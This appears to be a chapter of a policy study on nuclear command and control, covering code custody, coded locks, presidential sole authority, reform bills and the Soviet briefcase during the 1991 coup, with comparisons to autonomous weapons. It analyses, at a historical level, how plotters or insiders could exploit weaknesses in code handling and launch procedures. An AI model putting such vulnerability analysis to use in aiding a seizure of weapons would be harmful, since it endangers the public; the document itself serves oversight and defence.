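The launch procedure gives crews no step for checking whether the sender holds power lawfully. The president alone can order a launch, and Harold Hering, an Air Force major who asked in the 1970s how he could know that an order came from a sane president, lost his career over the question. Wiese reports that PRP screening weeds out people likely to launch without an order, and also those "less likely to turn keys when ordered". The Air Force has good reason for this, because deterrence would suffer if enemies expected crews to refuse. But as a result, the programme selects partly for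 obedience to any order that passes authentication.

The system also limits what a crew can achieve by refusing. Two crews' votes are enough to launch a squadron's missiles, so the other three crews could not prevent a launch by doing nothing. If one centre tries to block an authorized launch, several others can override it, and an aircraft can launch the missiles by radio if the crews underground are out of action. In Seoul in December 2024, soldiers gave lawmakers time to vote by obeying slowly. Missile designers worked to keep this kind of reluctance from stopping a launch.

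Screening also doesn't protect well against the people at the top. Bunn suspects that senior managers at a Pennsylvania nuclear company stole bomb-grade uranium for Israel in the 1960s, and concludes that safeguards against insiders must cover a site's leaders too. In the PRP, commanders usually decide which subordinates are reliable. The manual requires due process for anyone who loses certification, but a commander who had joined a plot could still try to remove the officers most likely to object.

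A two-person rule like the missile crews' would help protect an autonomous force against a rogue operator, who would need a competent accomplice, but it would do little against a faction that could send properly coded orders.

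## Who makes and keeps the codes

A lock takes control of a weapon away from the people who hold it and gives it to the people who generate, store, distribute and change its codes. A faction that has the codes, or the help of someone who works with them, can send properly coded orders without breaking the lock. A code works for anyone who knows it until somebody changes it. Someone who can change codes can shut out everybody who knew the old ones, and whoever generates codes can keep copies.

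Governments usually gain from moving control of weapons from garrisons to a small code staff, because they can screen and watch that staff more easily than every garrison that stores a weapon. But a plotter's best target may then be the office that keeps the codes, far from any weapon.

### The life of an American code

According to The Week's *Generating the nuclear codes and more*, the National Security Agency (NSA) generates and distributes every American unlock and launch code. At a largely underground site near Finksberg, Maryland, its staff oversee an automated process that makes and packages physical keys, and they log breaches in communications security.

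US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, passes the codes for Minuteman missiles to the missile bases. SpaceWar's *Updating The Code For Doomsday* (2004) reports that at Minot the codes arrived over a fibre-optic link in a vault on the base, where code controllers copied six types of code onto various media. Launch crews swapped the coded parts of their consoles, and maintenance teams took other coded parts to the silos. In Park's *The Code to Nuclear Security*, a sergeant at Malmstrom says his unit also generates codes. He probably meant that it turns the codes it receives into these parts, since Park also reports that the codes come from Strategic Command.

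While a squadron is changing its codes, a crew working on its own codes can't monitor its missiles, so a crew in another launch centre monitors them. If no other crew can, the chief of the maintenance team at the silo is responsible for the missile.

*90 MXG completes ICU II* (Post, 2024) describes how, until recently, teams from F.E. Warren, a base in Wyoming, visited 150 silos across 9,600 square miles every year to change the codes, because each silo had its own. They visited ten silos a day. Post reports that the work took 72 to 86 people to open the sites, change the codes, stand guard and carry the parts. A new system lets two missile officers change the codes remotely in one shift.

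Having fewer people handle the coded parts makes theft harder but concentrates power. If each handler has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a part in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among 16 handlers, about the most the old process used, is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6 percent. With two handlers, it is about 0.2 percent. But two people can now reach all 150 silos, while a corrupt team of three could once have tampered only with the silos it visited. Whether the two could load anything other than the official codes depends on technical checks that aren't public.

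The American bombs in Europe have PALs, and staff there recode them with equipment from Sandia, which also designs the locks. Sandia Lab News' *Modernized system to manage codes for nation's nuclear weapons complete* describes the system that entered service in the early 2000s. Staff lock, unlock and recode weapons with field equipment that fits in a case the size of a small suitcase. If a weapon can handle encryption, the code stays encrypted throughout, so the technician never sees it. This is a good defence against a dishonest technician, but the government still relies on about 160,000 lines of software, all written at Sandia, and on the people who decide which codes to load.

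The president carries authenticator codes, which prove his identity, while the military holds the codes that unlock the weapons and sends them out with an order. Staff have to keep both sets current, and they sometimes forget. Sokolski and Tertrais (2013), in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*, report that in December 1963, soon after Lyndon Johnson became president, the director of the White House Military Office found that nobody had updated the authenticator codes for six months.

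This division offers much less protection against a self-coup. The NSA, Strategic Command and the Air Force all belong to the Defense Department, and the president can dismiss the defence secretary. No judge or member of Congress holds any part of a code.

### Eight zeros

The people who set a code can make it worthless. Elliott's claim that Strategic Air Command (SAC) set the Minuteman codes to 00000000 probably goes back to Bruce Blair, who was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) wrote that SAC, which then ran the missiles, had installed the locks that Robert McNamara wanted and quietly set them all to zero. He thought SAC worried less about unauthorised launches than about the locks obstructing a wartime launch. The crews' checklist included confirming that no digit other than zero had been dialled in. McNamara believed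 that he had personally seen to the locks, and when Blair told him about the zeros in January 2004, he said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

The Air Force denied the story in a reply to the House Armed Services Committee, stating that a code of eight zeros had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman (Nextgov, *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*, 2014).

Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. The Minuteman manual of June 1973 describes a panel in the launch centre with eight thumbwheels, normally "set at 00000000". To unlock the missiles, a crew member only had to turn a switch 45 degrees, and the checklist had no step for entering a code. By March 1978 the manual required the crew to dial in an unlock code first. A declassified SAC history explains that in 1977 SAC took the enabling code out of the launch centres, which ended their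 "independent launch capability", and arranged for the code to arrive with the launch order.

These documents show that Blair was right on the practical question. Before 1977 a crew had everything it needed to unlock its missiles, although a quick unauthorized launch would still have required two keys and a second launch centre's vote. The denial may be true in a narrow sense, if the Air Force regards a panel left at zero as having no code, but the lock would have been just as useless.

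SAC made the change because it wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. It planned to let one officer sleep during a shift, which would weaken the two-person rule, so it needed a technical barrier to compensate. Blair had also been pressing the Air Force to activate the locks, and in 1977 he co-wrote an article on the terrorist threat to nuclear sites. His efforts may have helped, but the passage he quotes from the SAC history mentions only the plan to let an officer sleep.

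Blair mistakenly called the missile locks PALs. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, pointed out that the zeros belonged to a separate system that controlled the missile and would have stayed behind if someone had removed the warhead. Kennedy's 1962 order covered weapons for NATO, so SAC did not break it by neutralising the locks on missiles in Montana, though Blair could fairly say that SAC had ignored its spirit. Bellovin also wrote that the threat PALs were meant to meet had "nothing to do with our own launch officers". That goes too far, because Wiesner's memo to Kennedy listed unauthorized use by American troops among the things a lock might prevent.

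McNamara trusted a safeguard that SAC had disabled. SAC controlled the codes and had its own reasons to want the lock always open. A civilian leader who relies on a lock needs someone outside the military command to test whether it works.

### Ukraine's inherited missiles

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with a large nuclear arsenal that it couldn't launch. Time magazine later put the arsenal at 1,650 warheads and 176 intercontinental missiles. The Harvard researcher Mariana Budjeryn told Giacomo (2022), in *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*, that command ran directly from the units in Ukraine to Moscow. The leaders of the Soviet republics hadn't known exactly which weapons were on their territory.

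In mid-1993 many of the rocket units, including some with physical custody of warheads, swore loyalty to Ukraine, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. Moscow still kept operational control. If launches had depended only on the crews, those oaths might have given Ukraine control of the whole arsenal.

According to an official American history quoted by the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, the preplanned launch codes were in the rocket army's underground command centres in Ukraine, but the authority to launch was in Moscow. The common claim that Moscow held the codes is therefore too simple. The missiles may have needed a further code or signal from Moscow before they would accept the local codes. If so, Ukraine had part of what it needed and would have had to work out or bypass the rest.

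Estimates of how long that would have taken vary, partly because they measure different things. *Time* reported that senior Russian officers expected Ukraine to need six months to a year to decipher the codes. Those officers had a motive to make the danger sound urgent, since Moscow wanted the warheads back. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s nukeless fate* (2023) cites unnamed Western analysts who estimated 12 to 18 months for complete operational control. Budjeryn gave no figure, saying only that Ukraine could technically have established control "with some effort". None of these is a strong source, and nobody ever tested the estimates. Ukraine agreed in January 1994 to send the warheads to Russia, and that December it received security assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States in the Budapest Memorandum.

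Control over launch would not have given Ukraine a useful deterrent straight away. The missiles had ranges of 10,000 kilometres or more, which made them badly suited to most targets in Russia, and Ukraine had no plant to design or make replacement warheads. According to *Time*, Ukraine had also stopped letting Russian engineers do routine maintenance. Budjeryn found that few Ukrainian politicians wanted to keep the weapons as a deterrent. Most wanted compensation and recognition that the weapons were Ukraine's to give up.

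If the estimates are roughly right, a lock that holds for six months can outlast a coup, which is usually over in days. It protects much less against a breakaway state that has its own engineers and plenty of time.

### Britain's reliance on its officers

The commander of a British missile submarine can launch without outside input, as Sokolski and Tertrais noted in 2013. American and Soviet submarine commanders had the same ability until the early 1990s. Britain's free-fall bombs were hardly better protected, and Royal Air Force crews armed them by turning a bicycle-lock key until the service retired the bombs in 1998. France's early controls were even less formal, because Charles de Gaulle thought his commanders would know his voice.

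British practice depends on the officers' discipline and on procedures that require several of them to act together. Each new prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commanders of the missile submarines, and the navy keeps a sealed copy in a safe on each boat. A commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has left the British state unable to give orders. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread. These letters of last resort give an instruction, which could be to retaliate or to hold fire. They contain no code that the missiles need, so Britain relies on the officers to follow the instruction.

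Under this arrangement, plotters in London couldn't force a launch with a stolen unlock code. They would have to send an order that the officers at sea accepted as genuine. But if enough of a submarine's crew agreed to fire, nobody ashore could stop them by withholding a code. Britain has accepted this risk so that an enemy can't prevent the submarines from retaliating by destroying the government. An autonomous force couldn't easily copy the arrangement, since it has no officers on board to open the letter.

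### The maker of the lock

A government that generates and guards its own codes still has to trust whoever designed the device. The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments, which used them to protect diplomatic and military messages. In 2020 *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970 and arranged for many of the machines to use weakened encryption. Customers could choose and change their own keys, but the agencies could often read their messages anyway. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 on suspicion of spying, but the company's ownership stayed hidden for more than 25 years afterward.

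Being able to read a government's messages gives a supplier less power than being able to command its weapons, and there is no public evidence that a supplier has ever hidden a master code in a nuclear lock. But if a government sent its unlock codes through a compromised cipher machine, the supplier could read them. The risk of hidden access also helps explain why a state might refuse a lock from a rival. American officials raised PALs with the Soviet Union as early as 1971, and the Soviets weren't interested. They may have trusted their own methods more, but a government that accepted a foreign lock would need to be sure that its designers hadn't kept a way to open it.

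In the United States, a government laboratory supplies the locks for nuclear weapons, so the supplier and the customer serve the same government. A country that buys autonomous weapons abroad, or from a private company, may lack that reassurance, particularly if the manufacturer keeps the software signing key.

### Questions to ask of any lock

The following questions apply to a coded lock on any weapon.

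1. Who generates the codes, and could they keep a copy without anyone knowing?
2. Who can change the codes, and how many people must take part? The other key holders should find out about a change before they need to use their codes.
3. Does the weapon or its crew already hold everything needed to unlock it? If so, the lock protects only against outsiders who haven't won over the crew.
4. Who can release codes early in a crisis, and who can then make them useless again if the crisis passes?
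5. Who outside the command that operates the weapon has tested the lock recently, using the settings that the command really uses?
6. How long would it take skilled engineers who hold the weapon to replace or bypass the lock? The answer should be much longer than a coup is likely to last.
7. Who designed the lock, who maintains its software, and can the owner inspect both?
8. When a leader lawfully loses office, who cancels that leader's codes, and could the leader prevent it?
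9. Can one person dismiss or give orders to everyone who holds a code? In that case the number of code holders gives little protection against that person.
10. If the code holders are dead or out of reach, does the weapon become useless, or can somebody else unlock it? Anyone who can unlock it in an emergency belongs on the list of people whom a plotter might try to win over.

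## When it is unclear who may give the order

In the United States the president alone may order the use of nuclear weapons, without the agreement of any other official, court or committee. This power is known as sole authority. The locks, codes and crews exist to carry out the president's decision and to stop anyone else from making it. This works as long as everyone knows who the president is and trusts the president's judgement.

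The president's sole authority began as a restraint on the armed forces. President Truman had little to do with the written order that sent the first atomic bombs to Japan. The secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved it, according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists study. The armed forces planned to drop a third bomb on 19 August 1945, but Truman told them not to use another without his explicit approval, as *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) describes. The National Security Council put the rule in writing in 1948. President Kennedy said in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the decision to belong to the president, and that "History had given him this power."

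### What the briefcase and the card prove

A military aide, usually a major or an officer of equal rank, follows the president everywhere with a briefcase. The briefcase contains a list of prepared strikes and equipment for reaching the Pentagon's command centre. The president also has an identity card, nicknamed the "biscuit", with a random code from the National Security Agency. Some presidents keep the card in the briefcase and others in a pocket.

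To order a strike, the president calls the command centre. An officer there reads out a challenge, such as two letters of the military alphabet, and the president answers with the matching code from the card. The centre then turns the order into a message of about 150 characters and can send it within a minute or two.

The exchange shows the officer that the caller has the right card. According to Blair and colleagues, officers take a match as proof that the order comes from the president "or the next surviving member of the chain of command". At this point, nobody has to certify that the order is legal or that the president is thinking clearly, and nobody else has to approve it. Published accounts disagree about whether a second official must vouch for the caller's identity. Reader Supported News' *The President's Weapon* reports that someone in the room, probably the defence secretary,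 must affirm that the person using the code is the president. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* states that the secretary only gives advice if asked and "does not confirm the order". Even in the first account, the second official only confirms the caller's identity and has no say in the decision.

How much this matters depends on whether the military or the president starts the conversation. Peter Feaver, a political scientist, drew this distinction for senators in 2017. If the military wakes the president, missiles are on their way and the president may have less than ten minutes to decide. If the president wakes the military, there is no such deadline, and officers have time to ask why the president wants a nuclear strike.

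Robert Kehler, a retired general who once led Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers would use that time to ask questions, bring in senior officials and refuse an illegal order. Blair was much less confident. In *Loose Cannons* (2020), he thought a president could "definitely" succeed in launching without good cause, especially by choosing a prepared strike on an acknowledged adversary, because the designers built the system to "speedily enable, not block" a launch. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, expects legal doubts to lead to consultations and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Kehler's account of the first few questions is convincing, but it's much harder to predict what officers would do if the president heard them out and insisted.

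The safeguards are weaker still in a war. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle that he didn't worry much about a president going mad in peacetime, but saw little protection against one who was "erratic in a war". Lawyers check the prepared strikes against the law of armed conflict in advance, so an order that picks one of them already looks lawful. A wartime president can also argue that a strike would prevent something worse, and the officers who would have to accept that argument aren't lawyers. Weaver thought, for example, that an attack that killed 7 million Russian civilians could be proportionate if the president could show that it would save 170 million Americans.

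### Hering, Schlesinger and Milley

In 1973, Air Force major Harold Hering, who was training to be a missile launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training, decided that a launch officer had no need to know the answer, and discharged him. His question was fair, but a launch officer could have done little with the answer, because a crew underground knows almost nothing about why an order was sent. Feaver testified that subordinates presume an order is legal if it reaches them through the chain of command. Only the officers who take the president's call and the head of Strategic Command would know enough to object. Military law requires them to refuse an illegal order, but an order can be legal even if the president has lost his judgement.

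In 1974, as the Watergate scandal threatened Richard Nixon's presidency, his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly tried to add a check on Nixon's power to launch nuclear weapons. By Knight-Boyle's account, he told officers to get approval from him or Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, if Nixon ordered a launch. Axios' *The danger of "sole authority" on nuclear weapons* (2021) reports only that he asked officers to check with him first. Blair wrote of a "cabal" led by Kissinger, Schlesinger, the White House chief of staff Alexander Haig and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The accounts differ on who took part and on whether Schlesinger wanted a warning or a veto. A veto would have taken away Nixon's sole authority to order a launch. The officers had no duty to obey Schlesinger's instruction, and Nixon never ordered a launch, so it is unknown whether they would have complied.

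General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did something similar in January 2021, after supporters of President Trump attacked the Capitol. He advised officers in the nuclear command system to call him if the president gave a nuclear order. He had also telephoned his Chinese counterpart to say that the United States wasn't planning a nuclear attack. When this became public that September, critics accused him of inserting himself into a chain of command that didn't include him, and Senator Marco Rubio called for his dismissal.

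Milley told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication", not the chain of command. If the president ordered a launch, he said, he would join the conference that authenticates the order and ensures the president is fully informed. He was doing his job if he only reminded officers to include him in that conference, but he overstepped if they understood that they should wait for his approval, because the president doesn't have to consult him. His memo supports the first account, but he gave it to Congress when he was already being criticized.

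Both men seem to have wanted to protect the country from an unstable president, but a plotter could use the same method. A defence secretary who persuades officers to wait for his approval before acting on any order has cut the elected president off from the weapons, whatever his motives. The officers would have to judge those motives, probably in a few minutes.

### A president who is missing or disputed

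After a gunman shot President Reagan in March 1981, Reagan was separated from the aide carrying the nuclear briefcase. Hospital staff stripped off his clothes and threw them away with his authentication card still in a pocket, and the FBI later found the card in a hospital bin. No one could have launched a weapon with the card alone.

The larger problem was that for some hours the president was in surgery and couldn't have given an order, and nobody had formally taken his place. Vice President George Bush was on his way back from Texas. Haig, by then secretary of state, told reporters that he was in control at the White House, although the vice president and two leaders of Congress were ahead of him in the line of succession.

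From 1957 to 1968, standing U.S. orders code-named Furtherance directed an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. In October 1968, every adviser at a meeting with President Johnson urged him to revise the orders, and he did.

The 25th Amendment to the Constitution, in force since 1967, sets the rules for replacing a president who can't do the job. If the president dies, resigns or is removed, the vice president becomes president. A president who expects to be unable to serve, for example under anaesthetic, can hand power to the vice president by letter and take it back the same way. The vice president and a majority of the cabinet can also declare the president unable to serve, which makes the vice president acting president at once.

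A president who disagrees can write to Congress that there is no inability and resume office, unless the vice president and a cabinet majority repeat their declaration within four days. Congress then has up to 21 days to decide, and keeping the president out takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. The drafters meant the vice president to stay in charge in the meantime, but the text doesn't state this clearly for the first four days. Two people could therefore claim the presidency for more than three weeks, with no precedent to follow because nobody has ever used this part of the amendment.

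Such a dispute would expose a gap in the launch procedure. The vice president also travels with an aide and a backup briefcase. If both claimants had working cards, the officer at the Pentagon could authenticate both, but no code would show which of them was president. If staff had cancelled one card, they would have decided, before Congress voted, who could order a nuclear launch. Both sides would put them under enormous pressure, and the first order to arrive might be one claimant's order to cancel the other's card.

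A transfer is easy when nobody disputes it. Before his heart operation in November 1996, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, handed his powers to his prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, who later gave them back. Yeltsin had agreed to the handover, knew the date in advance and gave power to the person whom the constitution named. Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, writes that Yeltsin's entourage made "a big public fuss" when he took back the nuclear briefcase on waking from the anaesthetic. The briefcase had become a symbol of political authority, so it was important to show the public who had it. Five years earlier, by contrast, Soviet Vice President Gennady Yanayev claimed to succeed a president whom coup plotters were holding under house arrest.

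### Requiring a second approver

Some American scholars and members of Congress want to replace improvised checks like Schlesinger's with a legal one. *The President and the Bomb* (Betts and Waxman, 2018) argued for reform of the launch process. In an earlier version of the proposal, which Knight-Boyle describes, the defence secretary would certify that an order was valid and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could name a deputy, and the rule wouldn't apply during an enemy attack. At present neither the secretary nor the attorney general has a formal role in the process, as Whitlark (2019) notes. Betts and Waxman thought that relying on officers to disobey without clear legal backing was unreliable and bad for the Constitution.

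Two bills in the current Congress would restrict a nuclear first strike in different ways:

- H.R. 669, sponsored in the House by Ted Lieu, with a companion bill from Ed Markey in the Senate, would bar federal spending on a first strike unless Congress had declared a war and expressly authorized the strike. The clause that Sirota, in *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, quotes lifts the ban if the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs first confirm to the president that a nuclear strike has hit the United States, its territories or its allies.
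- H.R. 3564, from Scott Peters, would require the defence secretary to certify a first strike to congressional leaders no more than seven days beforehand. PolicySoup's *H.R. 3564 (119th) Bill Overview* lists exceptions for a declared war and for a confirmed nuclear attack on the United States or certain allies.

In June 2026 both House bills were still in committee, and H.R. 669 had seen no action since the day Lieu introduced it in January 2025. Markey and Lieu first introduced their bill in September 2016, and by 2019 it had 82 co-sponsors in the House and 13 in the Senate.

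The most obvious objection is that a missing or dissenting approver could delay or block the response to an attack. Critics add that an enemy who expected such a delay might be less afraid to strike. These are serious problems for a rule that covers every launch, but *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* explains that most proposals cover only first use. Under such a rule, officials would still have to decide quickly whether an attack had begun, and Knight-Boyle warns that disputes over this could confuse the chain of command. A president could also try to avoid the rule by claiming that an attack was imminent.

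The constitutional objection is harder to settle. Knight-Boyle thinks that giving an unelected official a veto over the commander-in-chief is unlikely to survive a legal challenge. Markey's bill includes nearly the opposite finding, that a first strike without a declaration of war would itself violate the Constitution (U.S. Congress, 2025). William Rehnquist, later chief justice, once called the scope of Congress's war powers "the most difficult area of all of the Constitution" (Mulligan, *Can Congress Limit President's Power To Launch Nuclear Weapons*).

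A president could also disobey such a law. In 2026 Congress passed a resolution ordering Trump to end hostilities against Iran. *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (Finucane and Bridgeman, July 2026) says he defied it. The missiles and crews needed for a nuclear strike are already paid for, so a ban on spending might not physically stop one. It would mainly give officers a clear legal reason to refuse, which Schlesinger could not offer them.

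The choice of approver matters at least as much as the rule. In October 1973 Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy, but the next official in line carried out the order the same evening. If each approver independently has an 80 percent chance of refusing, a president who can keep replacing them has about a 49 percent chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting consent by the third try. A president planning a self-coup would probably have chosen the defence secretary and the attorney general for their loyalty long before giving the order.

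Knight-Boyle reluctantly concludes that sole authority may be the best available way to control nuclear weapons for as long as they exist. Her reasoning depends heavily on the need to answer an attack within minutes. An order to send troops or machines against a parliament is rarely that urgent, so requiring approval from someone the president can't dismiss would have much smaller drawbacks in that case.

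According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, past reforms and even the president's sole authority to order a launch aimed to stop rogue commanders and mistakes. These measures guard the president's power against subordinates, so they offer little protection against a self-coup. Any resistance would have to come from a few senior officers, who would risk their careers.

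## The Soviet nuclear briefcase in the coup of August 1991

For three days in August 1991, Mikhail Gorbachev was the lawful president of the Soviet Union but had no way to reach its nuclear forces. He was on holiday at Foros, on the Crimean coast, and was due in Moscow to sign a treaty on 20 August that would give the Soviet republics more autonomy. According to the National Security Archive (2021), the planned signing was a key trigger for the coup. The plotters included the vice president, the prime minister, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the Soviet secret service. On 18 August they put Gorbachev under house arrest, and the next morning they announced that an Emergency Committee was running the country. The coup had failed by 21 August.

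### Three terminals and a command post

The Soviet nuclear briefcase, code-named Cheget, entered service in 1983. It held a portable terminal through which a leader could receive a warning of attack, confer with the other leaders and authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Gorbachev had one, as did Marshal Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, and General Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the General Staff, the armed forces' central command. All three terminals connected through a central command post. The World's *Moscow, December 25, 1991* (2016) describes Gorbachev's as a link to an underground centre outside Moscow run by the Strategic Rocket Forces, which controlled the land-based missiles.

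No terminal could fire a missile alone. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*, written the year after the coup, distinguishes between authorizing codes, which a leader uses to approve a strike, and enabling codes, which missile control systems need to fire. Gorbachev had authority over the weapons and his briefcase carried authorizing codes, but the military held the enabling codes, so the generals had the technical ability to use the weapons.

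Gennady Pavlov, a Soviet specialist with 30 years' experience of nuclear systems, described the launch procedure to a US Senate subcommittee that September. A warning of attack went to the president, the defence minister, the chief of the General Staff and the commanders of the three services that had strategic weapons. The chief and the commanders could then send a preliminary command, which gave crews access to the launch equipment but not the right to use it. If further warnings confirmed the attack, the political leaders decided whether to give permission, and the chief and the commanders decided whether to order crews to fire. If any step exceeded its time limit, the system blocked the weapons again.

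Soviet strategic weapons also had some protections that American ones lacked. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup*, Pavlov and Bruce Blair, the former Minuteman officer, told the senators that all Soviet long-range weapons had coded locks, including submarine missiles. Operational Soviet missiles carried explosive charges that could destroy them if someone launched them by mistake.

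### How Gorbachev lost his terminal

The fullest record of what happened to the briefcase comes from Valentin Stepankov and Yevgeny Lisov, the prosecutors who investigated the plotters. Tsypkin translated the main testimony. Nine General Staff officers had gone to Crimea with Gorbachev. Three at a time worked 24-hour shifts in a guesthouse about 100 metres from his house. The others stayed in a nearby town, in rooms without a radio, television or telephone. The officers were supposed to obey only the president, but KGB guards decided who could enter or leave the grounds.

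At 16:32 on 18 August all the lines at the guesthouse went dead except a radiotelephone to a local government exchange. Lieutenant Colonel Vladimir Kirillov, who commanded the watch, asked the exchange to connect him to Moscow, but the operator said the exchange had no contact with anyone. A few minutes later a KGB general, Vyacheslav Generalov, took Kirillov to see General Valentin Varennikov, the commander of the ground forces and one of the plotters. Varennikov told him that the communications centre was supposed to be off and would stay off for 24 hours, and that the president knew about it. Kirillov kept trying to reach Moscow, but after 17:00 the exchange stopped answering. When he asked the general in charge of the leaders' bodyguards what was happening, the general told him it was none of his business.

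At a meeting the day before, the plotters had agreed to cut Gorbachev's communication lines. The KGB chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov, later wrote that they wanted to stop him from contacting President Bush or Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic and their main opponent. If that is true, they weren't trying to seize the nuclear arsenal, and Gorbachev lost his link to it because that link ran through the same KGB-controlled communications as his other calls.

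In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who ran the General Staff division that served the president's terminal, learned after 17:00 that the connection had failed. According to The Moscow Times, he asked someone to look into it and went home as usual. At 7:45 the next morning, a duty officer told him that a rock slide near Foros had damaged the cable. Boldyrev had already heard about the Emergency Committee on the radio and guessed the real reason. He tried to telephone his officers, but the government exchange in Yalta refused to connect him.

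General Denisov, Boldyrev's superior, wanted the terminal and its crew back in Moscow. He couldn't reach the crew either, so he made a call, and one of Kryuchkov's deputies at the KGB gave permission to restore the lines. The General Staff therefore needed the KGB's consent to speak to the officers who looked after the president's nuclear briefcase.

The group's senior officer, Colonel Vasil'ev, had meanwhile arrived at the gate with the relief shift, knowing nothing about the coup. A KGB border guard told him that his pass was no longer valid and gave him a transistor radio. Vasil'ev heard an announcer say that Gorbachev was too ill to govern, although he knew that the president was well and expected to fly home that day. He went back to his lodgings.

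The duty crew left Gorbachev's compound by 14:00 on 19 August. At 19:40 all the officers took off for Moscow in the president's plane, with a terminal that no longer worked because its magnetic memory was blank. At the airport they handed the terminal and their pistols to the General Staff. Nikolai Sokov, in a chapter of the book that Sokolski and Tertrais edited, gives a slightly different account, in which Yazov ordered the terminal's return and Boldyrev flew to Crimea to collect it. In both accounts, the terminal had left Crimea by that evening. Sokov estimates that Gorbachev regained control about 73 hours after the lines went dead, while The Moscow Times reports that he returned to Moscow, and to the nuclear system, in the early hours of 22 August.

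### Who could have launched

Boldyrev told the prosecutors that cutting off the president's terminal disabled the whole command system, because without it "it is impossible to implement command and control". If that was literally true, the KGB left the Soviet Union unable to use its nuclear weapons when it cut off the telephones in Crimea. But Yuri Maslyukov, who headed the commission that oversaw the Soviet defence industry, said that the General Staff could still have launched a retaliatory strike without the president. Blair came to a similar conclusion, as did Stepankov, who had read Boldyrev's testimony and decided that the president's approval had never been necessary.

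Maslyukov's view is more plausible. Soviet planners worried that an enemy might kill the leadership at the start of a war, and a deterrent that depended on one man's briefcase would have encouraged such an attack. Blair's *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control* describes a system called Perimeter, which the General Staff could activate to ensure almost automatic retaliation if the leaders were dead or out of contact. Boldyrev's behaviour also fits Maslyukov's view better than Boldyrev's testimony does. An officer who believed his country had just lost its nuclear deterrent would probably not have gone home and waited for news of the repair. In his testimony, he may have meant only that the normal route for a presidential order was closed.

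Whether the plotters could have started a nuclear war without an attack on the Soviet Union is much harder to establish. Published accounts give four different rules:

- All three leaders had to agree. Pavlov told the senators that a first strike needed the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, as well as the commanders of the services whose weapons they would use. Under this rule Gorbachev's isolation ruled out a lawful first strike.
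- Any two terminals were enough. TIME's *Where Is the Football* reported in 1992 that Yeltsin's terminal worked only together with the defence minister's, and that the third set could replace either. If the same rule applied in 1991, Yazov and Moiseyev had what they needed between them.
- Any one terminal was enough. Bruno Tertrais writes in the same volume as Sokov that most informed sources say this about the Russian system.
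- The General Staff didn't need a terminal at all. Blair wrote that it had direct access to the unlock and launch codes and could start an attack "with or without the permission of political authorities". In his view, the power to launch rested with Yazov and Moiseyev for three days.

Some of this disagreement may be about words, since Pavlov was describing what the procedure required and Blair was describing what the General Staff could physically do. Both can be right if only training and fear stopped the generals from skipping the procedure. Blair and Pavlov were working together on a study of the two countries' command systems and testified at the same hearing, which makes this reading more likely.

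Kramer was more reassuring in *Warheads and Soviet Chaos* (1991), arguing that the national leadership and the Defence Ministry each held a separate set of codes and that nobody could use a weapon without both. If so, removing Gorbachev's codes would have made every launch harder, including retaliation against a real attack. But Kramer's argument fails if the generals had a way round the president's codes, as Maslyukov and Blair believed. It also fails if the plotters held both sets, as the Soviet space scientist Roald Sagdeyev feared. In the Los Angeles Times' *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991), he said that they had probably obtained the president's and the defence minister's codes, and that the chief of staff could launch by merging the two.

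Sokov gives the most detailed account of how the generals might have gained the power to order a launch. Normally, he writes, the defence minister's and the chief of staff's terminals let them advise the president but not order a launch. They could order one only after someone had raised the forces' alert level and the president's terminal had been silent for a long time. By 7 a.m. on 19 August, it had been silent for more than 14 hours.

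That morning the plotters raised the alert level. Sokov cites a former submarine commander who recalled that the Northern Fleet's strategic submarines, including those in port, got ready to fire. He also cites an airman at a base near Khabarovsk, in the Soviet Far East, who recalled that staff from the Defence Ministry directorate with custody of the warheads loaded nuclear weapons onto his regiment's aircraft. The aircrews received two envelopes, one with arming codes and the other with target details, and had orders to be ready to take off within an hour. About an hour later, commanders relaxed this to four hours. Sokov concludes that the plotters could bypass the service commanders when giving orders to nuclear units, since the head of the air force opposed the coup but didn't prevent the alert.

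The evidence for this is thin. The submariner spoke publicly twenty years later, and the airman's story comes from an anonymous blog post. An alert is also far short of a launch, and a defence minister might have been able to order one through ordinary military channels without using his briefcase. But if the airman remembered correctly, his crew had weapons, arming codes and a target on the first morning of the coup, and only the last steps of the procedure remained.

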